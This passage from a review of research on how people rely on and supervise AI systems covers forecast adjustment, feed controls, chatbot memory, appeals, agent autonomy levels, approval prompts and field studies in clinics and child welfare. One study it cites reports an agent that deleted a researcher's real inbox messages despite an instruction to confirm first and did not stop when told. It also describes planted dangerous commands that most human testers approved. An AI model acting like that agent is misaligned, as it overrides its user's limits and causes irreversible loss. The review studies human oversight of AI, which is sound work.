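| Change each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Change each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% | – |

(A fourth group in the first study could use the forecasts however they liked, and so didn't have to choose.)

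People wanted some control but were not very sensitive to how much they got. Those who could change the forecasts by up to two percentiles changed them by an average of 1.33 percentiles. The effect also applies to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, being able to make small changes raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose a model's from 46% to 69%.

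### Did greater use lead to better decisions?

The people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than those who couldn't. This was because more of them used the model, not because they improved its forecasts.

A third study, with 818 people, separated the two effects by assigning everyone a method for the first ten forecasts. People who had to use the model unchanged did significantly better than people who could adjust it freely. They also did slightly better than people who could adjust it by up to ten percentiles, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, and suggest accepting this to get people to use the model.

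For the next ten forecasts, participants chose their own method. Those who adjusted the model within the limit were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who left it alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who ignored it. More careful people may have favored certain methods, so these averages don't prove that the methods caused the differences. But the researchers had randomly assigned people the option of either limited or free adjustment, and those with the limited option did better.

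An organisation that wants its staff to use a good model could therefore let them make small changes to its forecasts. This works less well for a loan officer who knows that two missed payments were a bank error. Correcting the score might take a change of 30 points, which a two-point limit would block along with the bad changes. Participants in these studies saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did, so they had little to add. Dietvorst and colleagues note that larger adjustments may help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

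### Correcting the system for next time

The officer might prefer to correct the tool once rather than overrule it repeatedly. In 2015 Kulesza and colleagues tested a way to do this called explanatory debugging, in which people correct a classifier through its explanations. Their program classified messages as being about hockey or baseball and showed which words had counted towards each result. If an irrelevant word had counted, the user could remove it or change its weight, and see which predictions changed.

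Participants who used this program understood the system 52% better than those who used a conventional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. They could act on what the explanation showed them, whereas people in most of the explanation experiments described earlier could only accept or reject an answer. The task also suited them, because many people know that "puck" is a hockey word. A loan officer can't easily tell how much weight a missed payment should have.

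Giving corrections can also change how people see a system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes evidence that users who could adjust the weights in a program that recommends academic papers rated the same recommendations as more relevant, but that users who could only correct mistakes could come to underrate a system's accuracy and trust it less. One plausible reason is that correcting mistakes draws attention to them. More control can also require more mental effort, which leads some people to stop using the controls even when they work.

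### Controls that do little or nothing

A control can make people feel better about a system without changing what it does. *The illusion of control* (2018) tested a slider that was supposed to filter a Twitter feed by popularity but actually put posts in random order. According to a later paper, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues' *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), people with this slider were about one point more satisfied on a seven-point scale than people with no slider. They also readily found reasons why posts that didn't fit the setting matched it.

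Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with 762 people from a random sample of US households. Each browsed a feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control at all. This time the estimated gain in satisfaction was only about 0.13 points on the same scale, and further experiments with 123 regular Twitter users also found a small effect. Only people who moved a slider seemed to gain satisfaction, and fewer than a third of those who had one moved it. Using the placebo raised the estimated chance that someone would feel in control from 8% to 12%.

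The working slider didn't raise satisfaction much either, so a company couldn't use a satisfaction survey like this one to find out whether its control worked.

Other research also suggests that people are harder to fool than the 2018 result implied. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice, such as between lottery tickets with equal odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

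But people may value controls they don't use. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), participants tried a spreadsheet agent with a "plan mode" that let them follow and steer its work. They almost never used these features and got similar results without them, yet said the features gave them a sense of control. The paper treats this feeling as a benefit in itself. That is reasonable if the features would work when needed, but feeling in control isn't evidence that they would.

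YouTube's controls show how large the gap can be. For Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), Ricks and McCrosky recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser tool for studying YouTube's recommendations. In a randomised experiment, they tested what YouTube recommended after a volunteer rejected a video and the tool sent that rejection through one of YouTube's own buttons. They counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled the rejected video.

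| YouTube button | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One user removed a video about a grandmother who damaged her bones by eating cookie dough. Similar videos appeared within a week, and the original returned within about two months.

The volunteers were probably more dissatisfied with YouTube than most users, though random assignment makes this less of a problem for comparing the buttons. A similar video also isn't always an unwanted one, since someone can dislike one medical video and enjoy the next. But this can't explain why the button labelled "Not interested" had so little effect compared with blocking a channel. Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people, who felt that the controls didn't change their recommendations at all, when in fact they changed them slightly.

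### What a chatbot remembers

Some chatbots store facts about their users and use them in later conversations. In early 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page for this feature, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user. The system made the rest automatically from ordinary conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) similarly found that 96% of entries were made without a detected command. This second study identified commands by their wording, so it may have missed a few unusual ones.

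Users could still have control if a system stored information automatically, because they could review and delete entries later. Many people may prefer this to approving each entry. But it works only if they can see everything the system has stored. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, found that the agents stored more about users than users could see. It recommends a short notice whenever an agent stores something, with the type of information, the purpose and how long the agent will keep it.

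A list of entries may also mix what the user said with what the system inferred. A user might write that they slept badly before an interview, and the system might record that they suffer from anxiety. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a long-term study of a companion chatbot, therefore proposes showing statements and inferences separately, and linking each response to the memories used to produce it. A user who gets an oddly cautious answer could then find the wrong inference and delete it.

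Deleting a memory removes too much when the fact is correct but the AI brings it up at the wrong time. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) interviewed people who use AI companions, some of them for role-play. In one story, a character broke off a life-or-death conflict to comfort the user about a fear of thunder the user had mentioned before. The user might well want the companion to remember this fear but not to bring it up during such a scene.

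*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for assistants that offer help unasked, with one setting for what the assistant may observe and another for how far it may act. The paper notes that researchers know little about whether users think of these as separate limits.

### Contesting a decision

None of these controls helps the loan applicant, who doesn't use the tool. She needs a way to challenge what the bank did with the tool's output. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look", and draws on older work about how courts and public agencies justify their decisions. A designer therefore has to work out what the applicant must be told, whom she can contact and what that person can reverse.

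She first has to know that the tool played a part, why the bank refused her and how to appeal. EU law covers some of this, as described earlier. The reasons should be specific enough for her to answer. She can only protest against "insufficient credit score", but if the letter mentions two missed payments in March, she can send proof that the bank made a mistake.

Next, she has to reach someone with the authority to change the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests that a company set up an appeal unit separate from the staff who made the decision, with an outside body such as an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator as a further step. The GDPR also gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. But a human reviewer is not enough if the reviewer just follows the tool. Skitka's students followed an automated aid even when reliable instruments contradicted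 it. A bank could reduce this risk by having reviewers judge the evidence themselves before they see the score.

Finally, the bank has to be able to undo the decision and its effects. It can reopen the application and correct the record about the missed payments. If it has passed the wrong information to a credit agency, it has to correct that too, or the next lender may refuse her for the same reason. Some effects are permanent. If she needed the loan to buy a flat and the seller has found another buyer, a successful appeal won't get her the flat. When delay causes this kind of harm, the bank should offer the second look before the refusal takes effect.

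Appeals can also improve the tool. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends publishing overall figures on how appeals change outcomes and rules. If most appeals by seasonal workers succeed, for example, the bank has good reason to change how the tool treats their income. That change would also help later applicants who never appeal.

But appeals are a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong. Many people who could win won't have the time or confidence to try, and nobody appeals against a loan that the bank should have refused. To find those mistakes, the bank would have to review a random sample of all its decisions.

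## How do people supervise AI agents that act for them?

An AI that gives advice leaves the decision to a person, but an AI agent keeps acting until the person stops it. If it buys the wrong plane ticket, the money is already spent. The user therefore has to judge the agent's plans before it starts, its requests for permission while it works, and finished work that nobody watched. Research has mostly looked at AI that gives advice. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 recent works on decision support and found that the AI systems in them remained largely passive.

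Errors also add up over the steps of a task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. It will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 67% of the time. If a supervisor catches and fixes half of the mistakes, that rises to about 82%, but the supervisor has to check 20 steps, nearly all of which are correct.

### One trip, step by step

Suppose a traveller in London asks an agent to get her to a meeting in Amsterdam on Wednesday morning and home the same evening, for under 300 euros. The interface might let her answer questions, view information, pause the agent or undo what it did.

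| Step | What could go wrong | What the interface could do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent guesses when she needs to arrive | Ask when the meeting starts |
| Plan | It plans to buy the outward ticket before checking return flights | Show the plan and let her change the order |
| Search | It looks at only one airline | Show the options it considered; let her pause it and search herself |
| Payment | It chooses the wrong Wednesday | Ask for approval, showing the date, price and refund terms |
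| Message | It sends her itinerary to the wrong client | Ask first, or hold the email for a minute so that she can reverse it |
| Finished trip | She notices that the return flight is too early | Show what it booked; reverse the booking if the fare allows |

A bad search wastes a few minutes of the user's time, but a non-refundable ticket costs its full price, and an email can't be taken back once the client has read it. Pausing an agent is useful only if it stops the agent before the harm is done. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. An instruction typed to an agent is therefore weaker than a limit that the surrounding software enforces.

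### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developer designed it to work without the user's involvement. It names each of five levels after the user's role. The last column below applies the levels to the trip.

| Level and role | What the user can do | Booking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs all the work and calls on the agent for help | She searches, and the agent compares two fares when she asks |
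| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent finds flights while she chooses a hotel |
| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but may be unable to take over | The agent asks whether she prefers a low price or a later start |
| 4. Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent | The agent chooses the flights and asks her to approve the payment |
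| 5. Observer | Watches a log and can use an emergency off-switch | The agent books everything and she reads about it |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. A developer can have a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or safely let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple job. They consider level 5 hard to justify in most cases, with exceptions such as a closed test environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

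Other researchers grade autonomy differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the field has no standard scale and propose one that starts with systems that can carry out a single automated task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role, so "Level 3" can mean different things in two companies' documents.

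The user's role is the most useful basis for designing an interface because it determines which controls the interface needs. But users may do less than their role allows. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything is in practice an observer, and Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

### When people edit plans and approve steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two kinds of supervision with 248 online participants. An agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

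| Task | Neither | Approve steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights (good plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
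| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly, but individual tasks showed effects in both directions. In the currency task, the agent had combined two transactions into one step, so it carried out only one of them. Only people who could edit the plan could have fixed this, and few did. Approving steps did not let people go back and add the missing transaction. In the Japan task, the plan was good, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and approving steps let some people correct it.

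Editing also damaged good plans. On a five-point scale, the three good plans started at 5.0 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people had the chance to edit them. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The damage to good plans may matter more now, because better agents write more plans that don't need editing.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Of those who saw the flawed plans without being able to edit them, between 79% and 97% said yes. The researchers count all of this as misplaced trust. That is fair for the currency task, where at least 80% trusted a plan that never worked, but too harsh for the credit card task, where the flawed plan led to the right result 78% of the time without any help. Letting people edit plans or approve steps didn't improve the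 match between trust and quality overall, but it did increase mental effort and lower people's confidence, which was highest among those who had no part in the work.

Checking an agent's plan also can't replace checking its work. The researchers rated the agent's plan as perfect in 717 cases, but the result was still wrong in 235 of them, or about a third.

### Working alongside the agent

A more flexible interface lets people change the plan after work has started. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user and the agent first agree on a plan. The user can then watch the agent work in its browser, pause it, click on the page herself and hand control back. In one example, an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the booking link in the plan, interrupts the agent to choose another seat, and enters her own payment details.

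Twelve people tried an AI agent for an hour, supervising three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether an annual aquarium pass would save money. Most wanted to leave the agent in the background. One said that "watching what it's doing the whole time" would defeat the purpose. They liked editing the agent's plans, mainly to add preferences it couldn't have known. How closely they checked its work ranged from reading every screenshot and all the code to glancing at the result. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but trusted it anyway.

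Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with an LLM playing the user. The agent answered 30.3% of 162 difficult questions correctly on its own, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each one. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none, and this could account for most of the gain. An LLM playing a user also doesn't get bored or start another task, as the twelve people did.

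### Deciding whether to let an AI act

In both of these studies, people could inspect the agent's work in progress. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who had to delegate before seeing any work. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. A moderator read out clues that gradually got easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned the team ten points, but a wrong one could lose the team five and bar everyone on it from that question.

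Teams could mute an AI teammate between questions, which stopped it from answering by itself for the rest of the game. One team did this after an AI interrupted early to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. The researchers estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and the teams achieved 79% of the largest possible gain.

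Their timing was worse. Teams muted later than the ideal moment in 73% of decisions. In another 18% they muted too early, by almost ten questions on average. But the ideal moment is calculated in hindsight, using every question and answer. A team can't know that an AI is unreliable until it has made some mistakes, so part of the delay was reasonable.

Unlike a traveller, the teams were also experts and found out within seconds whether each answer was right. When two AIs offered different answers to a later question, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later on. Someone who books four trips a year through an agent would learn much more slowly, especially if she never finds out that it missed a cheaper flight.

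In the game, a muted AI could no longer answer by itself, but the team still saw its suggestions on questions they discussed together. This kind of control would be useful elsewhere, such as for a traveller who wants an agent to search for flights but not buy any.

### What users of coding agents do

The best data on everyday supervision come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Its users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. In a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, as The Decoder reports. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, this rose to over 40% among people with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work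 by the agent between two messages from the user.)

Experienced users may have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong, but at least some of the change has a simpler explanation. Users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action they could otherwise have rejected at the prompt. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session, leaving those who trusted it more from the start. And because manual approval is the default, beginners may not have changed the setting yet. Anthropic itself makes this last point in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier.

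Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that one of Anthropic's models has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A user who doesn't want to leave an agent unsupervised on a task it is as likely to fail as to complete is not being too cautious.

### Sound trust or habit?

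By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers blame "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This happens because people respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found habituation to security warnings.

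An approval rate can't show whether a user has stopped paying attention to an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 and an inattentive user who rejects 30 at random both approve 97%, but the inattentive user stops only about one of the harmful requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything it shows them. But this doesn't prove that they are careless with single commands. A plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one only because they want a detail changed.

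A better test is to plant a harmful request and see who notices. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

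The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% fits habituation, although people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session can't explain why 83% missed the command even early on. The testers may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, or not understood the command, or not cared because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing manual approval with its own product. The experiment is good evidence that prompts can fail badly, but 13.6% is not an estimate of the share of dangerous commands people catch in their own work.

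To tell whether people approve requests out of trust or habit, researchers would need to plant harmless copies of harmful requests in people's real projects, with their consent and at random points, and count how many safe requests they reject. People who are paying attention should also take longer over a request to delete a folder than one to read a file, and should be able to say afterwards what they approved. If they respond equally fast to both, they are probably clicking out of habit.

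Until someone collects such data, software shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a sign of what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn designers against this for the same reason.

### Many prompts or few?

One way to have agents ask for approval less often is to let people set rules in advance, such as "never delete anything". Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another had an automatic reviewer, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

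The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave worse protection. People with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. Based on the differences Yan reports, the figure was about 60% for people who had to approve each action and 54% for the automatic reviewer. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 themselves.

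Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. The categories may be a better explanation. Three of the four covered both actions the task required and actions that went too far. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked a purchase the user had asked for, so "ask" was the sensible choice. A narrower rule, such as "spend up to 300 euros on flights", could have settled more cases in advance. It is less clear why people approved more unwanted actions when they saw fewer prompts. A day with 18 actions is also too short to show whether fewer prompts would keep people attentive over weeks of use.

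Another way to reduce approval prompts is to sort actions by how hard they are to undo. In Magentic-UI, scrolling a page never needs approval and uploading a file always does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, an LLM decides whether to ask. This is consistent with Horvitz's reasoning about mixed-initiative systems. Half of the twelve participants thought approving an item for a shopping cart was unnecessary, but several wanted to approve payments. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study similarly singled out sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task.

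Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred confirming an agent's work at points during the task to confirming it all at the end. Someone using an agent to book a trip might approve the plan, then the chosen flights, then the payment. Each of these three prompts involves a real decision, so they are easier to take seriously than 30 prompts that are mostly about opening web pages.

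A prompt should also offer more choices than yes or no. If the traveller rejects a 6 a.m. flight, the agent can't tell whether she wants a later flight or a train instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to reject one action and to reject the whole approach, and four of the Magentic-UI participants asked for a third option.

### A record that people can check

Someone who lets an agent work in the background needs to find out later what it did. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as outputs, changed files and logs. They were less sure how an agent had made its decisions or used their data. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study struggled to pick up a task they had left running. They found the agent's written reasoning too long and preferred screenshots of the main steps.

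For the Amsterdam trip, a useful record would fit on one screen, with the details a click away:

- what the agent took the request to mean, including anything it assumed, such as hand luggage only
- what it booked, sent or changed, with the price and the time
- which of these actions the traveller approved and which it took by itself
- where it found its information, and what it looked for but couldn't find
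- where it departed from the plan she approved
- what she can still reverse, how, and until when

Where possible, these entries should be records produced by the actions, such as the airline's confirmation and the sent email. A summary written by the agent is easier to read, but if the agent has misread the date, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. If each line of the summary linked to the original document, the traveller could check the date in a few seconds.

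The record should also make omissions easy to spot. One Magentic-UI participant noticed that they had received only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. That was reasonable for recipes, but the participant could make the decision only because the omission was noticeable. If an agent checks five of six airlines and reports "the cheapest flight", the traveller has no reason to suspect that a cheaper one exists.

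## What happens in real workplaces and over months of use?

People in a reliance experiment typically make a few dozen decisions in one sitting, about cases that are already closed. Nurses, social workers and lawyers make decisions all day for years, alongside colleagues, with a queue of cases and a manager who watches the figures. Field studies of such workers confirm some laboratory findings but also reveal problems that most experiments leave out, such as an AI that gives no answer.

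### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, whose assessment could take up to ten weeks. Google Health built a system that detected the damage with over 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system.

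The MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' images. Its designers had made it refuse poor photographs to keep it accurate, but the nurses took many poor photographs because they saw dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload every image, and one nurse said that with a slow connection they could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

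Calibrating the nurses' trust better wouldn't have solved these problems, because nurses can't accept or reject advice they don't receive. A lower quality threshold would have produced more answers, but probably more mistakes too. Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

The model performed well outside the laboratory. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covered 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme and found that the model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The clinics' difficulties were with lighting, connections and follow-up appointments, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

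### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a tool that scores calls from 1 to 20 based on the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. Staff decide whether to investigate, but they need a supervisor's approval to leave the riskiest calls uninvestigated.

For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data, often a zero for a family that had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores to see how staff had responded to the errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been the same if staff had relied only on the displayed score. More than half of the investigated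 families in the first group later received services, compared with 15% in the second, which suggests that staff had chosen well.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate calls with an inflated score only when the score was in the highest range. The screen flagged some calls as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

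This looks much better than the laboratory results, in which people often accepted wrong advice, but staff may not have noticed the errors. They heard the caller and could see the family's correct records, so they may have recognised a serious case without paying much attention to the score. Staff investigated calls that should have had the flag about equally often whatever score the screen displayed, which supports this reading. Still, they didn't ignore the tool altogether. After its launch, they investigated more high-risk calls and fewer low-risk ones, while the overall share investigated stayed at about 45%.

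Many staff had also learned to do the job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no explanations. The researchers point out that showing staff its inputs could have exposed the fault, but could also have stopped them from looking at the original records.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours with 13 of the hotline's staff and found that they had information the tool lacked. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in a custody dispute had repeatedly reported each other, which can raise the score. Staff also investigated a family with a low score because a relative missing from the tool's records was visiting the child.

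Staff could draw on whole conversations, which gave them far more extra information than the single fact Zhang and colleagues hid from their model. Kawakami and colleagues relied on the staff's own accounts, so they couldn't check whether particular overrides were right.

### Following a score without trusting it

Staff sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. County analysts discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, and staff felt there was an unspoken limit they might exceed, although nobody knew of an official one. A supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Liao's model of reliance as a bet includes this expected blame, but an experiment that pays the same for every correct answer removes it.

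Staff had to write down their reasons for overriding the highest scores. The tool's designers meant this to encourage reflection, much like cognitive forcing. But only rejecting the tool's advice took extra work, and some staff accepted a high score to avoid it. In Buçinca and colleagues' design, people instead had to make the effort before they could accept a suggestion. Requiring a short reason for either decision would at least keep agreement from being the easier choice.

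The county deliberately told staff little about how the tool worked, to stop them from manipulating the score. Staff made a game of guessing scores, and sometimes left out a relative and ran the tool again to see what changed. They learned a lot this way, but some of their conclusions were wrong. Some thought that more people on a case always meant a higher score, when additional children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Several said they would use the tool better if they knew which factors affected the score. That is a reasonable wish, but the laboratory results suggest that an explanation might not improve their decisions.

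The tool's goal also didn't match the staff's. It predicted what would happen over two years, while staff cared most about whether a child was safe now. A worker who screens out a call despite a correct prediction of long-term risk isn't necessarily making a mistake, so the usual measures of overreliance and underreliance would not fit this job well.

### Did the scores help families?

Allegheny's experience can't show whether decisions improved because of the tool, since other things may have changed after 2016. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a stronger test, a randomised evaluation in Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records, more of the children at the highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care. Little changed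 for the others, and there were fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

The fall in reports is encouraging, but children moved into care may also have fewer occasions to be reported again. The tool gave supervisors only a score and left the decision to them, so the study also shows that a tool can be useful in practice without explaining each prediction.

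Scores had less influence in Douglas County, Colorado. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions there in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. They weren't opposed to algorithms in principle. The two studies involved different tools, but extreme scores seem to have mattered most in both, which makes sense if a middling score adds little to what staff already know.

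### Clinicians and a biased model

Results from medicine are less encouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states written cases of patients who couldn't breathe properly, with their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a systematically biased one, and about half of them also saw image-based explanations. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

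| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Explanations recovered about 2 of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI. By these averages, a model without explanations would lower accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased.

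Regulators had recently called for explanations to limit the harm from model errors, but this trial gives little support for that approach. It also shows that explanations can disappoint outside studies of online workers judging apartments or beer reviews. A smaller study, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also found little benefit from explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced those predictions.

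Experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

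| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These experts did much worse with wrong advice than the hotline staff, and a lack of other evidence may explain only part of the gap. The radiologists had only the image, while the hotline staff had a caller and a database, but Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had plenty of other evidence and still followed the biased model. Another difference is that no real patient depended on the experts' answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters, because automation bias has mostly appeared in diagnosis, where there is an answer to find, while people predicting someone's future behaviour have more often distrusted the algorithm. The size of the errors may matter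 too, because most of the wrong scores in Allegheny were close to the correct ones.

### Doctors with language models

An early trial found that doctors hardly benefited from using an LLM that performed better than they did. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some doctors an LLM in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This matches Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that when an AI is better than a person, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone.

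Later work suggests that this result depends on how doctors use the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites newer trials in which the gains seemed larger when doctors had been trained in AI or followed a planned way of working with the LLM. Most randomised trials, it adds, have used written cases. In its own trial, an AI instead made suggestions aloud during a simulated consultation, while the doctor was still asking questions. That trial also found a sign of overreliance.

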